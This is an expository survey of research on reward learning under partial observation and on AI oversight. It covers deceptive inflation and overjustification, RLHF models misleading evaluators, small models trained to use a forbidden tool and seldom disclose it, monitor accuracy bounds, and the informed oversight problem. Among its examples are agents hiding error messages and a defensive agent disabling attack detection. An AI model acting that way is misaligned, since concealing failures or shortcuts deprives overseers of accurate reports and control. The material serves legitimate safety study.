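Many learning programs explore by optimism: they assume an untried action is excellent until its reward shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how this fails. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one far away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, for which it is penalized. The optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so it can't correct its estimate, and it does the same again. As in the hard version of code review, the agent has to take an action that looks wasteful to learn anything. Their algorithm regularly seeks out whatever it has tried least, and they prove that it eventually finds an optimal policy if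 every reward can be observed in some way.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also covers problems where some rewards can never be observed. Its algorithm treats any reward it has not yet observed as the lowest possible. This alone would discourage the agent from looking for rewards it could observe with some effort, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes just for finding unobserved rewards.

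In solvable problems the algorithm approaches an optimal policy. In unsolvable ones it approaches the policy that does best if all the permanently hidden rewards are as bad as possible. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of this target on all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If reviewers read 5% of changes instead of all of them, ρ falls from 1 to 0.05 and the bound becomes 20 times as large. This was the first guarantee for these problems that covers a finite number of steps.

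The guarantee is of little use if the agent never sees a reward, because the algorithm then treats every action as equally terrible. Unless the agent can end the task early, only the penalties for monitoring distinguish one policy from another.

In one test, an agent crossed a grid to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and several squares whose reward of −10 was always hidden. The new algorithm learned to avoid the hidden squares, even when the monitor, while on, showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting them. Across 48 other benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in 5. However, the grid favours pessimism because the hidden squares really were as bad as possible. The new algorithm would have avoided them even if they had held treasure.

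Guessing from similar cases can do better than assuming the worst. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave their robot rewards only in the left half of a room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the data do not rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. A neural network trained on the rewards from the left predicted those on the right almost as well, and the robot watered the plants in both halves.

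They then added cacti to the right half, where watering one carried a penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different in its input. The network's average squared error was more than two billion times as large for hidden rewards as for visible ones. This ratio mostly reflects how closely the network fitted the visible rewards, rather than the size of its mistakes, since the true rewards all lay between −1 and 1.

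In another experiment, they trained 500 networks and chose policies that did well according to the most pessimistic of them. This cut watering of one unfamiliar plant by about 80% and increased watering of ordinary ones. In this test the robot had seen the penalty for cacti on the left, so it had some evidence that plants can differ. A company has the same problem if it trains a reward model only on the changes its reviewers read and some style of hard-coding never appears in those changes.

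### One score for two opposite faults

A learner that sees every reward can still be unsure how to improve. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, studied this with language models that write programs to play games. He used the term "feedback aliasing" for cases where different faults produce the same score but need opposite corrections.

In each run, a language model wrote a Python program, and ten agents all used it to play a game for 1,000 steps. The model then received its code and the results and revised the program, repeating this three times. Under sparse feedback, the results were only the average reward per agent. Under dense feedback, the model also received four measures with short definitions: efficiency (total reward per step), equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents still collect rewards) and peace. The instruction in both cases was to maximize the reward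 per agent. Gallego tested two models on two games, with three runs for each combination.

In the game Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent loses reward by cleaning it. With too few cleaners, pollution stops the apples from growing. With too many, the reward lost to cleaning outweighs the extra apples. The total reward is highest somewhere in between, so a mediocre score could come from too few cleaners or too many, and the model has to add cleaners in the first case and remove them in the second. Gallego argues that the extra measures distinguish the two cases, because too few cleaners lead to low sustainability and too many to low equality. The game Gathering doesn't have this ambiguity, because its apples grow back on a timer and the agents mainly need to stay out of each other's way.

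| Game | Model | Efficiency, sparse feedback | Efficiency, dense feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 54% |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 20% |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.2% |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 2% |

The programs differed as the explanation predicts. In the examples Gallego prints from Cleanup, the program written with dense feedback assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, while the one written with sparse feedback allowed only four particular agents to clean.

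Gallego ran each combination only three times, and the results overlapped. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with sparse feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with dense feedback. Efficiency adds no information to the sparse score, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward divided by 100. Any useful extra information must have come from the other three measures or from the written definitions. Gallego did not test these separately, so the experiment does not show that sustainability and equality account for the gain.

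The model is also much better off than a reviewer with no feedback, because it is given the score it has to maximize. Its instructions listed the scores of all earlier attempts, so it could find the right number of cleaners by trying several and comparing the results. But it has only three chances to revise the program, so a hint about whether to raise or lower the number helps it find the right one in fewer attempts.

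## Human preferences based on what the evaluator saw

A learning agent knows when a monitor has hidden a reward from it, but human feedback doesn't show the agent that the reviewer was missing information. A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed will still rate the change, based on a guess about what happened. Lang and colleagues work out what an agent learns from such ratings. In their model, the overseer is a person, usually called the evaluator, who compares pairs of results.

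### From beliefs to a training objective

Let a situation s be a whole course of events, such as every command an agent ran and its effects, and let G(s) be its true return. The evaluator sees only the record o = O(s). From this the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that could lie behind the record. The believed return of a record is the average

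(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summing over all s.

The evaluator prefers record o to record o′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)])).

An evaluator who believes two records have the same return is equally likely to choose either one. The choice becomes more predictable as the difference in believed return grows, and the number β sets how quickly. Researchers commonly use this rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, for evaluators who see everything. Lang and colleagues extend it to evaluators who must rely on their beliefs about the return. They consider the rule optimistic because real people choose less consistently than it assumes.

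Ordinary training treats each comparison as if the evaluator had seen s itself. With enough comparisons, the choice probabilities reveal every difference in believed return, and the training algorithm attributes those differences to the courses of events. If chance plays no part in what the evaluator observes, the algorithm therefore learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)).

The developers then train the agent's policy π to maximize J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s) over the courses of events that π produces. But the evaluator wants a high J(π), the average of G(s).

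Suppose a real fix is worth 10, a hard-coded one is worth −20, and the reviewer believes that 10% of passing changes are hard-coded. The believed return of a passing change is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. An agent that hard-codes every change scores 7 each time, while the company loses 20 per change.

The two objectives would be equal if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. A reviewer who knew that this agent always hard-codes would value a pass at −20. If the agent hard-codes exactly 10% of its changes, a value of 7 is 3 too low for each real fix and 27 too high for each hard-coded one, but correct on average. In general, the errors cancel because averaging correct beliefs over the records a policy produces gives the true probabilities of the courses of events. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that much could score the policy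 without looking at any records.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a course of events s is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). In the example above, E⁺ is 27 for a hard-coded change and E⁻ is 3 for a real fix. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under policy π.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

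- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. It corrects an unfair impression but gives up real value.

Neither definition involves intentions, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without planning to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

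Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic. Let π\* maximize J but not J_obs, and let π_obs maximize J_obs but not J. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is nonzero for any s, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π). Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π\*, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. Hence

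[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the bracket with Ē⁺ is positive, and overjustification if the bracket with Ē⁻ is positive. The algebra also holds for random observations, but the theorem requires deterministic ones because ordinary training maximizes J_obs only when observations are deterministic.

The theorem describes the form a failure takes, but not how likely or how large it is. Overestimation alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad, because Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overestimates the best available policy.

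### Hidden error messages

In their first example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also make the command discard error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r. Successes appear in the log either way.

If the log shows the driver and nothing else, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failed installation, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The believed return of this log is 1 − h(5 + r), while a visible failure has a return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

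h < 5 / (5 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before training favours visible errors over hidden ones. The table gives the average returns at r = 1 for two combinations of the chance of success and the evaluator's belief.

| After installing the driver | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
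|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When the chance of success is 50%, training selects the policy that hides errors, although logging them is better. This is deceptive inflation, since the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. If the evaluator were more suspicious, with h above 5/6, training would select the policy that logs errors.

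But suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the agent should stop after installing the driver. An evaluator with h = 0.9 takes the silent log for a hidden failure, so training selects an attempt with visible errors, even though it will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the attempt's only advantage is that its log rules out a hidden failure. With a less suspicious evaluator, training selects an attempt with hidden errors instead. No value of h makes stopping look best, because an attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

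### Needless verbose logs

The second example starts after an agent has installed Python. It can now try to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. Default logging records only errors, so a log with no errors means either that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. A verbose option proves success but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want. This text reduces the value of a success by r.

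Let d be the probability of success that the evaluator assigns to an installation after seeing a silent log. The table shows average returns relative to stopping after Python, for a 50% chance of success and r = 1.

| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return, d = 0.9 | Apparent return, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with default logging | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
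| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A trusting evaluator assumes that the installation worked, so training selects an agent that skips NumPy. If the evaluator is suspicious, training selects verbose logging instead. The selection changes when 5d equals the apparent return of verbose logging, which happens at d = 0.3 here. For a chance of success w, the threshold is d = (w(6 − r) − 1)/5.

The evaluator never sees default logging as the best policy, even though it is. Default logging produces either the same log as skipping NumPy or a log that shows a failure, so the agent learns a mistake whatever the evaluator believes, and that belief only determines which one.

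Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training small reward models on choices from a simulated evaluator. The behaviour switched where the formula predicted in every CUDA setting and all but four of the NumPy settings they tried.

An evaluator can't always solve this by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions, which could be a coding agent's options to decline a task, hard-code the outputs or attempt a real fix. Suppose a real attempt sometimes fails, and the agent then declines the task. If the reviewer prefers passing changes to declined tasks, hard-coding scores highest because it passes every time. If the reviewer prefers declined tasks, the agent declines everything. No pattern of preferences makes the real attempt the single best choice.

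### Return functions that fit the same feedback

Part of the problem is that ordinary training ignores the evaluator's limited view. If the developers know the evaluator's belief B exactly and instead fit the rewards to the returns the evaluator believes occurred, whether unlimited feedback determines the true return function depends on two matrices.

For example, a coding agent might make two changes a day, each either a real fix with reward x or a hard-coded one with reward y. The matrix Γ converts these rewards into the return for the whole day by counting how often each occurs.

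| Day (rows of Γ) | Real fixes | Hard-coded changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two real fixes | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |
| Two hard-coded changes | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the reviewer notices hard-coding only when both changes contain it, because they then look suspiciously alike. The matrix B contains the reviewer's beliefs.

| Record (rows of B) | Two real fixes | One of each | Two hard-coded changes |
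|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing odd | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Suspiciously alike | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of rewards can produce. Here it consists of the lists (2x, x + y, 2y). The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every believed return the same. Here it consists of the multiples of (−1, 4, 0), because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.

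Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the evaluator's choices exactly as well as the true one if and only if it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to

ker B ∩ im Γ.

They call this set the ambiguity. The constant is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. In the example, the ambiguity contains only zero. A multiple of (−1, 4, 0) has a last entry of 0, so y must be 0. The first entry must then be twice the second, which is true only if both are 0. The feedback determines the returns because the two believed returns differ by 1.8(x − y), which gives x − y.

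If the reviewer noticed nothing odd on any day, there would be just one record. With beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reviewer would believe its return to be 1.6x + 0.4y. Lowering x by 1 and raising y by 4 would leave this unchanged, so the feedback would fit rewards that favour hard-coding.

In the NumPy example, the learner can resolve the ambiguity. Only two courses of events, a silent success and stopping after Python, produce the same log. Every other log has only one possible explanation, so the feedback gives its return directly. The learner can find the penalty for a failure by comparing the returns of an immediate failure and stopping at once. Adding that penalty back to the return of "install Python, then fail" gives the return of stopping after Python. The return of a silent success is then the only unknown in the believed return of the shared log, and the learner can solve for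 it as long as d isn't 0.

The CUDA example does leave an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. From the feedback, a learner can infer only the average return of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, adding 100 to the return of one and subtracting 100 from the return of the other changes none of the evaluator's choices. A learner that happens to assign the higher return to success with error messages turned off will train the agent to hide errors, even if it has a perfect model of the evaluator.

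Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that uses the evaluator's belief, at r = 1.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief after a silent log | Ordinary training | Training with the belief model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Install and log errors | Stop | Stop |
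| NumPy, 50% | Silent success, 90% | Skip NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | Silent success, 10% | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Ordinary training failed in all four cases, and the belief model led to the best policy in three. It failed in one of the two CUDA cases, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and they attribute its success to luck, so only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. The test conditions were also favorable, because the learner knew the evaluator's belief exactly and received the exact choice probabilities for every pair of courses of events.

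Using the right belief model can even give worse results than ordinary training. Suppose two equally good actions leave the same record and a third, better action leaves a different one. Ordinary training ranks all three correctly. A learner with the belief model may choose a return function that fits the feedback but ranks one of the first two actions highest, because the feedback determines only the average of their returns. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when several return functions fit the feedback.

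### Beliefs in the evaluator's own concepts

People who read an installation log do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of machine states, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that matter to the evaluator. Each course of events s has a list of feature strengths λ(s). After seeing o, the evaluator believes that the strengths are ε(o). The true return is the sum of the strengths in λ(s), each multiplied by the evaluator's reward for that feature. The feedback is the same sum with ε(o) in place of λ(s). The two lists can differ even when the evaluator sees everything, so the model also covers cases where the evaluator misreads the evidence.

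One of their examples uses four features of code: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four pieces of code and notices no vulnerabilities, although one piece contains one. The feedback then doesn't constrain the reward for vulnerabilities at all, so a learner could infer that they are desirable. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity.

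Suppose the evaluator gives 2 to the code with the missed vulnerability, which appears to be valid and to have no other features. The fifth piece is also valid but gets −3 because its vulnerability is visible. The reward for a vulnerability must then be −5, so the learner can correct the first piece's score from 2 to −3. But it needs another way to detect the vulnerability that the evaluator missed.

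Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever every λ(s) is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o). The evaluator can misjudge many cases without creating ambiguity, as long as the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the feedback.

Developers don't have a list of the evaluator's features, but a substitute model can work if it covers the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any rewards in the true model, it has rewards that produce the same returns and feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any of its rewards that fit the feedback give the true returns.

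For example, a substitute might split vulnerabilities into memory errors and injection flaws. It covers the original model if the strengths of these two features always add up to the strength of "vulnerability", both in the code and in the evaluator's beliefs. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. If the evaluator has noticed only injection flaws, their feedback does not determine the substitute's reward for memory errors, whereas the original model had a single reward for both. A broader model may therefore need more varied feedback.

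Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internals of large AI models. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to map a language model's internal activations linearly to features that people can interpret. A linear translation from these features to the evaluator's would guarantee coverage if it worked for both the features' actual strengths and the strengths the evaluator believes they have. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and nothing yet guarantees that such a translation exists for a real evaluator.

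### When the belief model is slightly wrong

An obvious objection is that nobody will ever know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues answer it with a robustness theorem for cases without ambiguity. Suppose the learner's belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, measured by how far the difference can stretch a vector of length 1. If ρ is small enough, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

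‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ ‖G‖ Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1).

Y measures the size of B, restricted to the return functions that rewards can produce. X is large when very different return functions lead to nearly the same believed returns. The estimated value of any policy is off by at most the same bound, so the policy with the highest estimated value is worse than the true best policy by at most twice that bound.

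The guarantee can be very weak. If there are two possible actions, and after each signal the evaluator is two-thirds sure which one the agent took, then X = 9, Y = 1 and Q = 981. In this case the theorem applies only up to ρ ≈ 0.027, where it allows an error about 27 times as large as the returns.

The actual error is much smaller in this example. If the developers assume that the evaluator is 70% sure, the inferred difference between the two actions is one sixth too small, but the better action still ranks higher. Small mistakes matter more when the evidence is weaker. If the evaluator is 51% sure and the developers assume 49%, the inferred difference has the wrong sign and training favours the worse action.

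The theorem also doesn't help in cases like CUDA, where an ambiguity remains even if the belief model is exact. Lang and colleagues mention that one could avoid relying on a belief model by mixing a few full reviews with many partial ones, which take less work, or by letting the evaluator question the agent.

### Evidence from trained models

The problem appeared in practice before this theory existed. Lang and Forré recall a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball.

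In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in language models. People with limited time or expertise judged whether the models' answers were correct, before and after the models were trained with human feedback.

| Task | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
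| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training increased the evaluators' approval without necessarily making the answers more correct, and people accepted wrong answers much more often. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the ordinary reward caused much of the effect. These results fit the theory of deceptive inflation, but they don't test its thresholds, and they come from models that are now two years old.

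Ratings can also be wrong because evaluators give them before the consequences happen. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before the product arrives may know everything that happened in the conversation and still misjudge how useful the advice will be. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, in which the user's return depends only on the interaction itself.

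*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a reward based only on results can favour a hidden shortcut. The researchers trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, but the models could also use a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. The reward depended on success at the task, regardless of how the model got its answer.

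| Model | Forbidden tool use before training | After training | Correct answers without the tool, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

After training, the models used the tool but presented the result as an ordinary web search in only about 5% to 15% of cases. That makes sense, because the reward did not depend on whether they disclosed the tool. No human rated the answers, so the experiment tests the incentive that a partial view creates but not the theory of evaluators' beliefs.

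The results were less uniform in a role-playing task, where an agent with a hidden mistake or improper motive had to decide whether to admit it to a user. Li and colleagues write that training brought deception close to 100% in all their tasks, but this does not match their figures for this one. Deception rose from 88.3% to 93.4% in Gemma, but fell from 80.9% to 76.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 69.0% to 30.9% in Qwen3-8B. The reward in this task was a reward model's score for the conversation, and no tool guaranteed a high score.

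Li and colleagues also trained the models with a penalty based on the full record of what the agent did. A monitor model, which was also being trained, searched the record for deception, and another model checked its findings. In the search task, use of the forbidden tool fell to 0.0% in all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without it.

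## Having the agent's evidence without its understanding

Li and colleagues stopped their models from using the forbidden tool by letting a monitor search the full record, where a tool call is easy to recognise. A full record helps less when the overseer can't work out what it means. The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed this as the informed oversight problem in 2016. In this problem, the overseer has to choose rewards that lead the agent to do what it believes is best for the overseer.

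### Two ideal reasoners

Christiano begins with an agent and an overseer who are both ideal reasoners, meaning that they immediately draw every conclusion that follows from their information. Let U(a) be the value of action a to the overseer, and let I_A and I_B be what the agent and the overseer know. The overseer rewards each action with its best estimate of the value, R(a) = E[U(a) | I_B]. If both start from the same prior and I_B includes everything in I_A, then

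E[R(a) | I_A] = E[U(a) | I_A].

This is the law of iterated expectations. The overseer may know more than the agent, but the agent cannot expect that extra knowledge to raise or lower the estimate on average. The action with the highest expected reward is therefore the one the agent itself considers best for the overseer.

Real reasoners have limited time, so two of them can have the same data and still reach different conclusions. Suppose the agent finds an argument that an action the overseer values at 7 is really worth −20. If the overseer never considers that argument, the agent can predict the overseer's error and get a higher reward by exploiting it than by avoiding it.

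An overseer can lack the agent's understanding even when it is the smarter of the two. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), gives an example in *Informed oversight*. Suppose a large Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and the agent finds one and submits part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match the agent's entries, so it can't tell whether those entries belong to any full solution. Maximizing the reward is safe only if the overseer's estimate is "efficient" relative to the agent, meaning the agent can't predict that the estimate will be too high or too low.

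### Plagiarism, and a string that may not be random

Christiano's standard example is an agent that should produce original art. A painting copied from an obscure source can look as original as a new one, so the overseer has to know which works influenced it. If the agent looked the source up in an external memory, the overseer can check the lookups. But the agent may have memorized the source during training. The evidence is then somewhere in the numbers that make up the agent's neural network, and Christiano expected overseers to need new techniques to find it.

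The other example is a string of bits that should be random. Let O be SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits and nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. An honest agent submits a uniformly random string. A dishonest one picks a 100-bit seed x, puts three ones in front of it, and submits the scrambled result, O(111x).

A truly random string has this form with probability about 2⁻¹⁵⁶, so in principle the overseer could tell the two kinds of string apart almost perfectly. But it might have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion seeds per second. The overseer sees every bit of the string and knows exactly how a dishonest agent would make one, yet both kinds share a cell and have to get the same reward. jessicat mentions that the overseer could reward the agent for producing its string in a provably random way, but doubts that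 this would work for very different problems.

### Why Blackwell's order leaves this out

Blackwell's order ranks views by their value to someone who uses every signal perfectly. Suppose a second view shows the overseer the string and its seed, if it has one. The overseer can then recognise a dishonest string by applying O once. But in Blackwell's order the second view is practically no better than the first, because the string almost certainly determines the seed and a reasoner with unlimited computation could work it out.

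Other theories of information take the user's limits into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures only the information that a given class of predictors can extract. Computation can increase this quantity, for instance by decrypting a message, whereas in standard information theory, processing a signal never adds information. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) gives an extreme case from quantum physics. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a common measure of how distinguishable two states are can be infinite for an observer with unlimited computing power and zero for one with limited computing power.

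More information can even harm an overseer who reasons badly. Monitor C, from the earlier example, catches half of hard-coded changes, so a company that loses 20 from a wrong merge should still reject every change. If the company assumes that unflagged changes are safe and merges them, it loses 1.00 per change on average, compared with 0.90 without the monitor. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that anyone who always prefers more information, and can always exploit strictly more of it in some decision, must update beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) similarly finds that ranking experiments by garbling matches their value in decisions only for people whose updating is essentially Bayesian.

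### Evidence that monitors hold but do not use

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how much of a monitor's failure comes from missing evidence and how much from using evidence poorly. The monitors were language models that read a short exchange in which a customer asks for a personal detail and an assistant supplies one. They had to decide whether the detail was the customer's own or had leaked from another customer's data.

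Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of exchanges without and with a leak. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean exchanges it approves and the share of leaks it blocks. If it approves the set of exchanges A, this equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁, so no monitor can exceed

½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

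Xu could set the distance exactly. When the leaked detail was as plausible as the customer's own, the distance was 0 and no monitor could beat 50%. When the leaked detail was always of the wrong type, such as a blood type given as an address, the distance was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. For seven of them, adding a one-sentence instruction to check the type raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when the distance was 0, as the bound implies.

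In cases where the exchange alone was useless, Xu also gave the monitors extra information, such as a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed.

| Information besides the exchange | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true detail | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Under the rule, monitors with no extra information had to imagine a second run, which did not help. The other rows show that even monitors that had the right answer often failed to compare it with the exchange until they were told to.

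The exchanges were artificial, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones. Xu's setup is also the easy version of Christiano's problem, because Xu knew what the monitors should check and could tell them in a sentence, which nobody can do for the random string.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

Christiano considered rewarding the agent for an informative explanation as well as for its action. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that the two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would make the action look worse.

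Suppose a coding agent cannot find a real fix. It can decline the task for a score of 0, or it can hard-code the outputs, which the reviewer values at 7 without an explanation and at −20 with one. An honest explanation also earns a bonus b. The agent hard-codes the outputs whatever the value of b, since a score of 7 is already better than declining. It gives no explanation if b is below 27 and explains if b is above 27, because the bonus then makes up for the lower score.

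Saunders suggests that the reviewer score each action before reading its explanation, using all earlier explanations, and give a bonus only for new information. The agent then gets 7 + b the first time it hard-codes and explains the trick. The next time, the reviewer recognises the trick, and the agent gets −20 and no bonus. The agent has no reason to save an explanation for later, because training treats each attempt separately.

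This works only if the reviewer can generalize from one explanation to similar tricks. Saunders adds that the agent may be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it, and that training would be harder because the agent earns a bonus only once for each kind of explanation. The approach would still leave tricks that nobody can explain in general terms.

### Rare detection and large penalties

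An overseer who catches bad actions only occasionally could make up for this with larger penalties. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* develops this idea and quotes Jeremy Bentham, who made the same argument about criminal punishment in 1789. If a forbidden action gains the agent 1 and the overseer catches it with probability q, then with a penalty of P the agent's expected payoff is 1 − qP, which is negative only if P is greater than 1/q. At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty has to be above 100.

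Saunders applies this to an agent that writes essays using a library too large for the overseer to read. The overseer compares each essay with a random selection of books. If the library has a million books and the overseer reads 100 of them, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching an essay that plagiarizes one book, so the penalty must exceed 10,000. For the string, the overseer could test one random seed, but the chance of a match is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the penalty must exceed 10³⁰.

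The calculation is still correct at that scale, but no agent would receive the penalty in training. Saunders assumes that the agent correctly models how the overseer assigns rewards, so it can account for a penalty it has never received. An ordinary reinforcement learner that relies on the rewards it has received would learn that cheating is safe.

The method also depends on how often the detector flags permitted actions. If it does so with probability f, a permitted action that gains nothing has an expected result of −fP. The forbidden action is worse than this only if (q − f)P is greater than 1.

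| False alarms on permitted actions | Penalty needed at 1% detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 100 |
| 0.5% | More than 200 |
| 0.9% | More than 1,000 |
| 1% | No penalty is enough |

When the detector flags permitted and forbidden actions equally often, a larger penalty lowers both expected results by the same amount, so the forbidden action's expected result stays higher by 1. Even if the detector flags only 0.9% of permitted actions, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the expected result of each one by 9, so the agent would rather do nothing if it can. Saunders avoids this by assuming that the detector never flags a permitted action.

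An agent that isn't sure what is forbidden has further reasons to behave oddly. Saunders imagines an agent that could write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble several existing books by accident, which raises the chance of a penalty. The agent therefore writes about the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It also prefers actions whose faults, if any, are hard to detect.

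Setting the penalty to a fixed amount c divided by the actual probability of detection would remove both distortions. The expected penalty would then be c times the probability that the action is forbidden, however easy the action is to detect. But Saunders calls it unrealistic to assume that the overseer knows the detection probability, and suggests using a lower bound, which only partly solves the problem.

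### Whether this is a separate problem

In an online exchange with Christiano, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that informed oversight was a separate problem and asked for an example with higher stakes than art. Christiano described an agent that defends a computer system and gets a high reward when the overseer believes no attack took place. The agent can earn this reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack, and an overseer who watches every bit that crosses the network may still not notice.

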